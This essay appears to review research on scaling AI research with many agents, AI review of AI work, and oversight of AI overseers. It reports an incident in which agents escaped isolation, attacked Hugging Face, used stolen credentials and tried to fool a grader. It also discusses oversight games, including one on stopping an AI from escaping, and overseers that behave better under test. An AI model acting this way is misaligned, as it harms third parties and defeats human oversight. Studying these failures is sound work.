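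To see when the ceiling would start to matter, suppose AI labour grows tenfold every year, while the ceiling starts at ten times today's labour and triples every year.

| Years from now | AI labour | Ceiling | Labour that adds to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 270 | 270 |

Labour reaches the ceiling when 10^*t* = 10 × 3^*t*, after about 1.9 years. From then on, useful research effort grows threefold a year instead of tenfold, and by the end of the third year 73% of the labour adds nothing.

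Nobody has measured the ceiling, and its starting height matters as much as its growth. If it started at 100 times today's labour, labour would take about 3.8 years to reach it, by which time a short intelligence explosion might be over. But Forethought's example multiplies research labour by 900 all at once. That would exceed a ceiling of ten times today's labour on the first day, while a ceiling of 1,000 times would leave all the labour useful at first.

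Trammell's argument weakens a common inference from past algorithmic progress to an intelligence explosion. Researchers have estimated how fast algorithms improved compared with how fast the effort put into them grew. If algorithms improved more slowly, both Trammell's model and the standard ones predict that AI research on a fixed supply of inputs will not explode. If they improved faster, the standard models predict an explosion, but in Trammell's model that prediction also requires an estimate of how fast the ceiling rises.

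### What sets the ceiling for AI research

Part of the limit comes from experiments, because training a model consists largely of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but each experiment takes just as long until somebody invents faster chips or better methods. A company also could not avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Trammell points out that even if each of the 10 trillion numbers in a large model could take only two values, nobody could store all the possible models, let alone test them.

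A million AI researchers are useful only if they coordinate. They have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread across promising directions and combine what they find. Trammell thinks AI systems may be much better at this than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records. They also presumably won't leave to start a competing company. He expects replacing human researchers with AI to cause a large one-time jump in the ceiling on what adding researchers can achieve, but a growing number of AI researchers could still reach it.

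The similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate also makes each extra copy less useful. Trammell writes that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project had this problem when they started without separate directions. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can train different copies in different ways. These copies would share less of the knowledge that makes them easy to coordinate, so a company would have to balance variety against ease of coordination.

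The ceiling limits only the gains from having more researchers. If each AI researcher becomes cleverer or chooses better experiments, the same number can achieve more.

### What happens in small teams

Most experiments on coordination have used fewer than ten agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most careful comparison, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025. The tasks came from six benchmarks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams that took one of four forms:

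- independent agents that never communicated, with a program that simply joined their answers together
- agents under a central coordinator, which divided the task and checked the results
- agents that debated with each other as equals
- a mixture of a coordinator and direct discussion

Each team shared roughly as much computation as a single agent got, so a team could not win simply by doing more work.

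On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. Different members could read the news, search company filings and study the firm's operations at the same time, and the coordinator then combined their findings. On the Minecraft task, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could craft an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and pressing a button. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, so most of the effort went into needless messages. Averaged over all tasks and team structures, working in a team made almost no difference.

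AI research includes work of both kinds. Running a hundred small tests of separate ideas is like the financial task, because agents can do them at the same time. Finding out why a training run failed is closer to the Minecraft task, because each clue determines where to look next.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Single agents failed on 53% of the tasks, independent teams on 63%, and teams with a coordinator on 54%. A coordinator therefore prevented most of the harm from splitting up the work, but on average it did not make the team better than a single agent. The independent teams were also a weak baseline, because they had no step for comparing answers or voting on them.

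When Kim and colleagues tested teams of AI models on a web-research task, the workers' strength mattered more than the coordinator's. Teams with strong workers and a weaker coordinator beat teams with the opposite arrangement for all three companies' models. This gives some support to the idea that a mediocre AI manager could be good enough, at least when the job is to search for facts and the workers need little direction.

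Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent can solve more than about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust result, and the threshold fit 15 of 16 combinations of models and tasks on two of the benchmarks. But the relationship between a single agent's score and the benefit of extra agents was not statistically significant in the strictest test, which accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The 45% figure is therefore better treated as a rule of thumb.

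The fixed budget is the biggest reason not to apply these results directly to an intelligence explosion. Each trial used an average of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), shared by the whole team. With more than three or four members, each agent had few tokens left for thinking. A company in a hurry would buy more computation. The experiment shows how best to use a small token budget, but it is much weaker evidence of what a large team could achieve with a large one.

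*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in teams of agents that built applications, token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose again. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares such patterns to the growth of firms, which get cheaper to run as they expand until they become too large. However, the turning point in token use per agent is not a parallelisation ceiling, because a team of 20 agents that wastes tokens might still finish sooner or do better work than a team of eight.

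### Why teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems that used models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The team sorted the failures into 14 types, many of which also occur in badly run offices. Some agents had unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Others acted on conflicting assumptions or failed to pass on what they knew, and some declared a task finished without checking it properly.

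*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, cites a breakdown that attributes about 42% of failures to how people specified and designed the system and 37% to misunderstandings between agents. Most of the remainder involved poor checking or stopping too early. This suggests that better organisation can help even when the model stays the same. In one system that imitates a software company, giving the agent in the role of chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. But this change fell far short of solving the problem, and Cemri and Pan concluded that many failures need deeper changes than better instructions.

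Researchers were still finding failures of this kind by late 2026. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions between agents about subjects such as medicine, finance and coding. Many failures appeared only after the agents had read each other's answers, when they agreed too early, ignored an objection or dropped a correct answer because most of the group disagreed. Mistakes in the opening round were not the main problem. The study shows that communication can spread mistakes as well as correct them, but it covers only failed discussions, so it cannot show how often teams go wrong. Pitre and colleagues recommend keeping minority answers under consideration and checking the evidence again before the group decides.

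This is a hard problem for a research manager, because a group that abandons unusual ideas too soon loses the benefit of its variety. Human groups do this too, but copies of one model have less variety to begin with.

### An AI chief executive

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent manage a real but very small business, a kiosk in its San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Decoder reports that Claudius lost money and that employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at absurdly low prices.

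For the next phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on it to perform. Cash set business goals and approved strategies. Anthropic also moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and provided better tools for tasks such as tracking stock. Under Cash, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although Cash struggled with authority, according to The Decoder. The business became profitable and expanded to New York and London.

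Anthropic changed the models, tools and management together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the AI chief executive. A summary of *Project Vend* suggests that set procedures and price checks helped more than pressure from management. The chain of command was also easily disrupted. When employees were choosing a name for the chief executive, Claudius mistook this for an election and nearly replaced Cash with an employee called Mihir before people intervened.

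The AI manager's trouble with a kiosk suggests that it would also struggle to run a research company, which is far more complex. But these models were more than a year behind the best ones by late 2026, and OpenAI has since run a much larger team of agents with a much more capable model.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the speed can become infinite, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

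OpenAI's researchers set the goal after hearing a rumour on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They put an unreleased model to work on all the open problems, divided the agents into groups, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For example, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite.

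About 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other prize problems and showed them the new result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received ideas this way. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

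Within a group, the agents could message each other freely, and OpenAI mentions no appointed managers. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

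The agents seem to have kept messages manageable by sending relatively few. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, or about 18 pairs for every message sent. If those 10,000 agents did all the work, each sent only about three messages an hour and produced around 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so most of their effort went into working rather than communicating. But one message may have reached many agents, so reading could have taken more of their attention than these averages suggest.

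Each agent also produced about 13 million tokens on average, more than 2,500 times the budget of a whole team in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The limit of three or four agents that they found for tiny budgets clearly does not apply here. The effort is strong evidence that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem without a detailed human plan. OpenAI's agents had also coordinated on a large scale in July 2026, outside their instructions.

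The Navier–Stokes effort does not show how many of the agents were useful. OpenAI did not report running the same problem with 1,000 agents, which might have found the proof as quickly or not at all. A search for a proof also needs only one success, so it still succeeds if 9,900 agents follow dead ends and 100 find the proof. A company that trains a new model, however, has to combine hundreds of changes into one system, and a single bad change can spoil the rest.

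The goal was also unusually clear. It stayed the same for the whole 88 hours, and the agents could test each step of an argument against the rules of mathematics. By contrast, the leaders of an AI company have to weigh speed against cost and safety, divide computers between teams and revise their plans when a competitor releases something better. In OpenAI's effort, people made the decisions that most resemble running a company, such as which problems to attempt and when to move resources between them.

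After the agents finished, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the proof passed. This makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, provided the Lean version states the problem correctly. TechSpot noted in September that mathematicians outside OpenAI still had to review the paper. By early October the Clay Mathematics Institute had not formally accepted the proof, although it appeared to regard the question as settled.

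### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, then comparing their progress. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. If 100 agents made more progress than ten, and 1,000 made more than 100, but 10,000 made no more than 1,000, the limit for that problem would be somewhere around 1,000 agents.

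If researchers watched one team for a year, its progress might slow either because the team had grown too large or because it had already found the easy improvements. Groups that start from the same point and run for the same fixed period have the same easy improvements available, so any difference in their progress has to come from their size. Each agent would also need its own share of computing power, because otherwise the experiment might measure a shortage of chips.

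Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools and see how far the ceiling moved. This would help show how quickly it might rise once AI systems were improving those tools themselves. Researchers could also study past improvements to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently of each other, a large team could have found them all at once, but extra agents would have saved less time if many depend on earlier ones and so had to be found in sequence.

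Even if many agents could work together productively on NanoGPT, it would be uncertain whether they could do the same on the largest models. A NanoGPT run takes minutes and produces a clear score, while a full-sized training run can take months. Ten thousand agents might stay busy with small experiments but still have to wait for the same large training run to finish.

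## How reliably AI systems check each other's work

Thousands of agents produce far more results than people can read, so a company that relies on them needs AI systems to do most of the checking. An AI overseer may deceive people on purpose, which is a separate problem, but even an honest one will miss some mistakes. The value of its checks depends on how many mistakes it misses, how often it objects to sound work, and whether a second reviewer would miss the same mistakes.

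### When checking is easier than doing

Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute, even if it took an hour to solve. In research, formal proofs are the closest equivalent, because an ordinary program can check every step, as one did with the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof.

Tests with known answers also make work easy to check, provided they cover whatever might go wrong. A program that sorts names may pass a test on ten English names and then fail on the first name with an accent. If one agent writes both the program and the test, it may overlook accents in both. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that the tests coding agents wrote for themselves barely lowered the agents' chance of submitting faulty work.

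The design of an experiment is harder to check because the flaw is often an omission. Suppose an agent reports that training a model on easy examples first made it better at programming. The code runs and the statistics are right, but sorting the examples by difficulty also put the short ones first, and the ordering by length might explain the whole gain. A reviewer can notice this only by thinking of an explanation missing from the report, which takes much the same skill as designing a better experiment.

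A reviewer can refute a safety claim with one counterexample but cannot confirm it by reading, because the claim also covers situations nobody has tried. For a long-run strategy decision, such as whether to spend next year on a new kind of model, reviewers can check the plan's arithmetic but must rely on their own forecasts for the rest until the year is over.

### What automated code review catches

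Code review is somewhere in the middle, since tests reveal some bugs but a reader has to spot the others. The best-known evidence from real work is a retrospective test by Anthropic, in which automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

Anthropic did not say how often its reviewer would have objected to sound code, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of the bugs. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to new kinds of bug. Anthropic describes the old bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code, but Claude now writes most of the company's code, and a Claude reviewer may find it harder to spot mistakes made by another copy of Claude.

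Anthropic also did not explain why the reviewer missed the other two thirds of the bugs. Some may have appeared only under heavy traffic, in which case reading the code would not have revealed them. Others may have been visible in the code, and a better model might find them.

Cuadron and Gupta's results are less encouraging. They gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 coding requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent started each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code it had left behind, without being told whether that code had passed hidden tests. On average, the agents completed 95% of the requests when they attempted them individually, but only 51% of the chains.

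Some of this is arithmetic. If each request has a 95% chance of success, all 20 will succeed only about 36% of the time. Mistakes also led to further mistakes, because a request failed about twice as often when the code beneath it was already broken. The agents ever fixed only 14% to 33% of the test failures. When the agents' earlier code had passed the hidden tests, they could build on it almost as well as on code by human developers, so the trouble came from unnoticed mistakes rather than a generally poor programming style.

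Cuadron and Gupta also asked models to judge whether finished code was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted how many known bugs its reviewer found, while Cuadron and Gupta counted correct verdicts on both good and bad code. But their result is a strong reason not to assume that a model that writes good code can also tell good code from bad.

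The agents did better with reliable feedback from outside. When told that a request had failed and given one chance to repair it, they completed 59% of the chains instead of 51%. They fixed between a tenth and a third of the mistakes they had missed when told only that the request had failed, and between a quarter and a half when also told which test had failed. The repairs also caused some new failures. The share of chains in which a test that had been passing began to fail rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

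Reviewers that can rewrite code may make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude and OpenAI's Codex review their own and each other's programs. One reviewer fixed a draft by replacing a wrong method with a correct one, while another broke a working draft by tidying up a delicate boundary case. Reviewing their own drafts had opposite effects on the two models, probably because one had already checked more of its work the first time, so a second look had less to add.

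### Weaker overseers and stronger workers

In an intelligence explosion, often only people and older, weaker models would be available to check the newest model's work. Methods for supervising a more capable system are called scalable oversight. Two of the best known are debate and weak-to-strong supervision.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. A judge that can't find a flaw in an argument may still recognise it once the opponent points it out. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), weak models can judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability is too large. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that stronger debaters make the judge only modestly more accurate.

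In weak-to-strong supervision, the method used in the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers and can overtake it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens across 180 training runs. On average, the strong models started at 75.1% accuracy, and their weak supervisors, which had already been trained on the tasks, were at 79.2%. The strong models reached 82.5% after learning from the supervisors' answers, compared with the 86.3% they would have reached by learning from correct answers.

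Part of the gain came from knowledge the strong model already had, which the training brought out. The rest came from knowledge only the weak model had, so the gain was larger when the two models made different mistakes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the method does not work on every task. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

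Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each model had a general rating, taken from a public website where people compare chatbots' answers, and two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. If the overseer's rating in a game is *E*ₒ and the opponent's is *E*ₚ, then

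probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₚ − *E*ₒ)/400))

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
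|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is the highest, but a judge who guessed at random would score 50%. Checking is also harder in these games than in ordinary work, because an honest worker does not hide its mistakes.

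The estimates already include the benefit of chaining, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, as in a stepwise handover. To see what this can achieve, take the simplest version of the theory, in which a point of general ability is worth one point in the game to both sides. Let *G* be the total gap in ability and *A* the overseer's advantage when the two sides are equally capable. Every one of *n* steps has to succeed, so

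probability that the chain succeeds = (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*)

If the gap is 800 points and the overseer's advantage is 400, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps raise this to 25% and four raise it to 33%, but with eight it falls to 27% because each extra step adds another chance to fail. If the overseer has no advantage, a single step succeeds only 1% of the time and a longer chain does even worse. Chaining therefore helps only when checking the work is easier than doing it.

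The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the models in the study are now old and the estimates go beyond the data. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. The broader finding has lasted better, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* still cites it as evidence that oversight succeeds less often as the gap grows. Cuadron and Gupta's review test gives somewhat more cause for concern, because current models failed to judge code reliably even when agents of about their own generation had written it.

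### Mistakes that models share

When a company's reviewers are unreliable, using more of them works well only if they make different mistakes. If a worker and its checker tend to make the same mistakes, they have correlated errors, and the checker misses those mistakes.

Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 90% of questions correctly. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance:

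(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that it does not count two different wrong answers as agreement and takes into account how confident each model is in each answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without a list of correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy, and it extended to similar models from other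 companies.

In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The comparison covered only multiple-choice questions and did not establish the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in a larger collection of models.

Recent models still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6% of questions. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%, so the second judge would miss most of the first one's mistakes.

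Hossain and colleagues express the loss as a number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The errors of the three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, so together the models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. On a set of safety questions, the errors of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges were just as correlated. These judges were right only 71% of the time on average, and a majority vote was right 68% of the time.

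Models on larger panels also make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, which account for about one in six of the average model's mistakes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The answers counted as correct were the majority view of 100 people, so some of the supposed mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

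Copies of one model are the most likely to make the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. Thirty estimates from the same model typically carried about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty from different models carried about as much as 1.65.

AI systems may be no better at checking each other's work on strategy questions, where nobody can look up the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so newer ones might differ, but the results from Hossain and colleagues give little reason to expect their errors to be more independent.

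### What more copies can catch

An invented example shows why shared mistakes put a limit on review. Suppose that *p* = 5% of all work is defective and that a share *c* = 20% of the defects is invisible to every copy of the reviewing model. Each copy also misses a share *m* = 1/3 of the remaining defects, independently of the others. With *n* reviewers, the share of all work that contains an undetected defect is

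*p*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*^*n*)

The last column below shows what would happen if each reviewer missed just as many defects but all of its misses were independent.

| Reviewers | Undetected, with shared blind spots | Undetected, if all misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Adding a second copy of the reviewer helps a lot. By the fifth, nearly all the remaining errors are ones that no copy can catch, and even a thousand copies could not bring the error rate below 1%. A company that assumed each copy missed errors independently would think that five reviewers had made its work about nine times more reliable than they really had.

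More reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose each copy wrongly objects to 5% of sound work, independently of the others, and one objection is enough to send work back. Out of 10,000 pieces of work, a single reviewer finds 267 of the 500 defects and wrongly flags 475 sound pieces. Five reviewers find 398 defects and wrongly flag about 2,150 sound pieces. The four extra reviewers find about 130 more defects but also raise almost 1,700 more false alarms, each of which somebody has to investigate.

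The company could require two objections, but then it would miss more defects. Studies of automated review therefore have to report both missed defects and false alarms, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) does when it combines several readings of the same code. The paper also describes 2024 research in which trained critic models caught more bugs than unaided people but sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone.

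A good reviewer can also hide how often an agent makes mistakes, which Azevedo (2026) calls masking in *Minimal Oversight*. In his example, an agent gets two thirds of its work right and a reviewer catches 70% of the mistakes, so 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agent is ready for more freedom, even though it depends heavily on the reviewer. Azevedo's theory has had little testing outside simulations, but companies should still take the simple step of recording how often agents are wrong before anyone corrects them.

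He also gives a formula for how much work needs review. By this formula, a company in the invented example could not get undetected defects down to 2% with one reviewer, even if that reviewer read everything. With two copies of the reviewer reading each piece, they would have to cover at least 84% of the work.

### Making the second check more independent

Adding a different model can lower the limit. Suppose a second model also has blind spots covering 20% of defects, but only half of those defects are in the first model's blind spots. One reviewer of each kind leaves 1.2% of the work with an undetected defect, compared with 1.4% for two copies of the same model. Two of each leave 0.65%, compared with 1.05% for four copies. As more reviewers of both kinds are added, the figure approaches 0.5%, compared with 1% for copies of one model.

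There is some direct evidence that adding a review by a different model helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using a different model. The study is also small, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

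Adding variety can reduce accuracy, because the models that differ most from the leading ones tend to be weaker. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own. In Song's experiment, review by a cheap outside model was no better than the original model's review of its own work. Even a different kind of automated judge may make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of a specialised judging model's confident errors, although disagreement among the human raters may explain some of this.

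Tools such as test programs and proof checkers do not share a model's reasoning habits, which is why a plain report of failure helped the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study. However, someone has to decide what the tools check. If a model writes the tests, they can miss the same errors that the model does, and if people write them, the work takes up the human time that the company was trying to save.

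Experiments can expose mistakes that every reader has missed, but repeating one takes as much computing power as the original, and computing power might be scarcer than reviewers during an intelligence explosion. Repeating an experiment exactly also reproduces any mistake in its design. A better check would change whatever else might explain the result, but a reviewer has to think of that explanation first. For example, if training on easy examples first seemed to help, but the easy examples were also shorter, a new experiment could keep the order of difficulty and mix long and short examples.

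When there is too much work for people to read, they can check a random sample of what AI reviewers have approved. If 1% of the approved work is defective, a sample of 300 pieces will contain three defects on average, and there is only about a 5% chance that it will contain none. At two hours per piece, checking the sample takes 600 hours of human work, whether the agents produced 10,000 pieces or a million. Unlike full human review, sampling can therefore keep up with growing output. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share.

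Checking a sample shows roughly how many defects remain, but it doesn't remove the ones outside the sample. The company also needs a new sample whenever a new model changes the kinds of mistakes agents make, which might happen every few months or faster. Sampling only works if people can recognise the defects, so it is much more useful for code than for safety claims or long-run strategy.

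## Whether an AI overseer can itself be trusted

An AI overseer that never made an honest mistake could still recognise a fault and approve the work anyway. Making it more capable would not fix that.

An AI overseer may be untrustworthy because it shares the worker's aims. If a model is misaligned, so is every copy of it, including the one that checks the others. An overseer that doesn't share the worker's aims may still side with it. The worker's record explains why each step seemed sensible at the time, and an overseer that reads millions of words of it may start to judge the work from the worker's point of view. Human auditors can have the same problem with clients they have known for years.

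An overseer that learns from human approval may learn to please its reviewers instead of judging correctly. If the reviewers are in a hurry to release a model, the overseer may learn to approve too much.

### Who checks the checker

People who don't trust an AI overseer could use a second one to check it, but then they need a reason to trust the second, and adding a third raises the same problem. This regress ends when they have evidence about an overseer that doesn't depend on another AI system's assessment.

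People can gather evidence about whether an AI overseer is trustworthy by checking a random sample of its decisions. This is a good way to find habits, such as approving code without tests, but a poor way to catch a single bad decision. If one approval in 10,000 lets a dangerous successor AI through, a random sample of 300 approvals has only a 3% chance of including it. People would therefore have to check all of the most important decisions and sample the rest.

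People can test an AI overseer on cases with known answers, for example by planting faults in the work it reviews. If it finds all of 100 planted faults, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of faults like those. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Neither figure holds if the overseer can tell a test from real work and behaves better in tests.

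Another option is to add an overseer from a different developer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden aim that would lead it to approve dangerous work. Ten copies of that model would all share the aim, so the chance is still 5%. If two models each have a 5% chance of such an aim, their flaws are independent, and either can block the work, the chance that both would approve it for this reason falls to 0.25%. Even models from different companies share many mistakes, so the real figure would probably be between the two.

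The most direct evidence would come from reading a model's aims in its internal workings. People would then depend much less on its behaviour or on other overseers, but nobody can yet read aims this way reliably. Developers can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, which is often frank. But the model itself produces this text, so it may leave out what determines the model's behaviour, and monitoring that relies on it can fail.

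### Long chains of command

Instructions travel in the opposite direction, from people down through layers of AI managers. Suppose each layer passes on its instructions faithfully 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that an instruction gets through *n* layers intact is

0.99^*n*

which is about 90% for ten layers and 37% for a hundred. A company could put a checker at every layer to compare what the manager received with what it passed on. If each checker catches nine distortions in ten, a layer loses only 0.1% of instructions, and a hundred layers deliver about 90% of them intact.

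The checkers help only if they do not share the managers' flaw. Suppose the 1% consists of instructions that every copy of the model misreads in the same way, such as taking "get this test to pass" as permission to change the test. The first manager misreads the instruction, its checker agrees, and every layer below makes the same mistake. The chain is then right 99% of the time whether it has one layer or a hundred. That is much better than 37%, but adding managers or checkers cannot raise it.

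A shared flaw is also harder to notice. Independent mistakes make layers disagree, which people can investigate, but copies with the same flaw agree with each other. A figure of 99% from ordinary work may be far too high in an unusual situation that brings out the flaw in every copy at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Something like this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which was already available to the public.

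OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded private code.

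Many of the agents had been given tasks with no solution. OpenAI's technical report says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI had not set up any check on how the agents reached their answers, but the agents expected the program to read their transcripts and reject any answer reached in the wrong way. They spent days trying to satisfy a grader they had imagined, which is an extreme case of seeking approval.

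OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. Training had sometimes rewarded its models for answers they got by cheating or tampering with their environment, and both became more common as training went on. The models had also learned to cooperate through an official tool, and OpenAI believes this habit spread to unofficial channels. Copies of a model have the same training, so hundreds of agents were ready to join in.

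The agents could recognise that the attack was wrong. According to METR, one of them called it malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and first asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the third agent obeyed.

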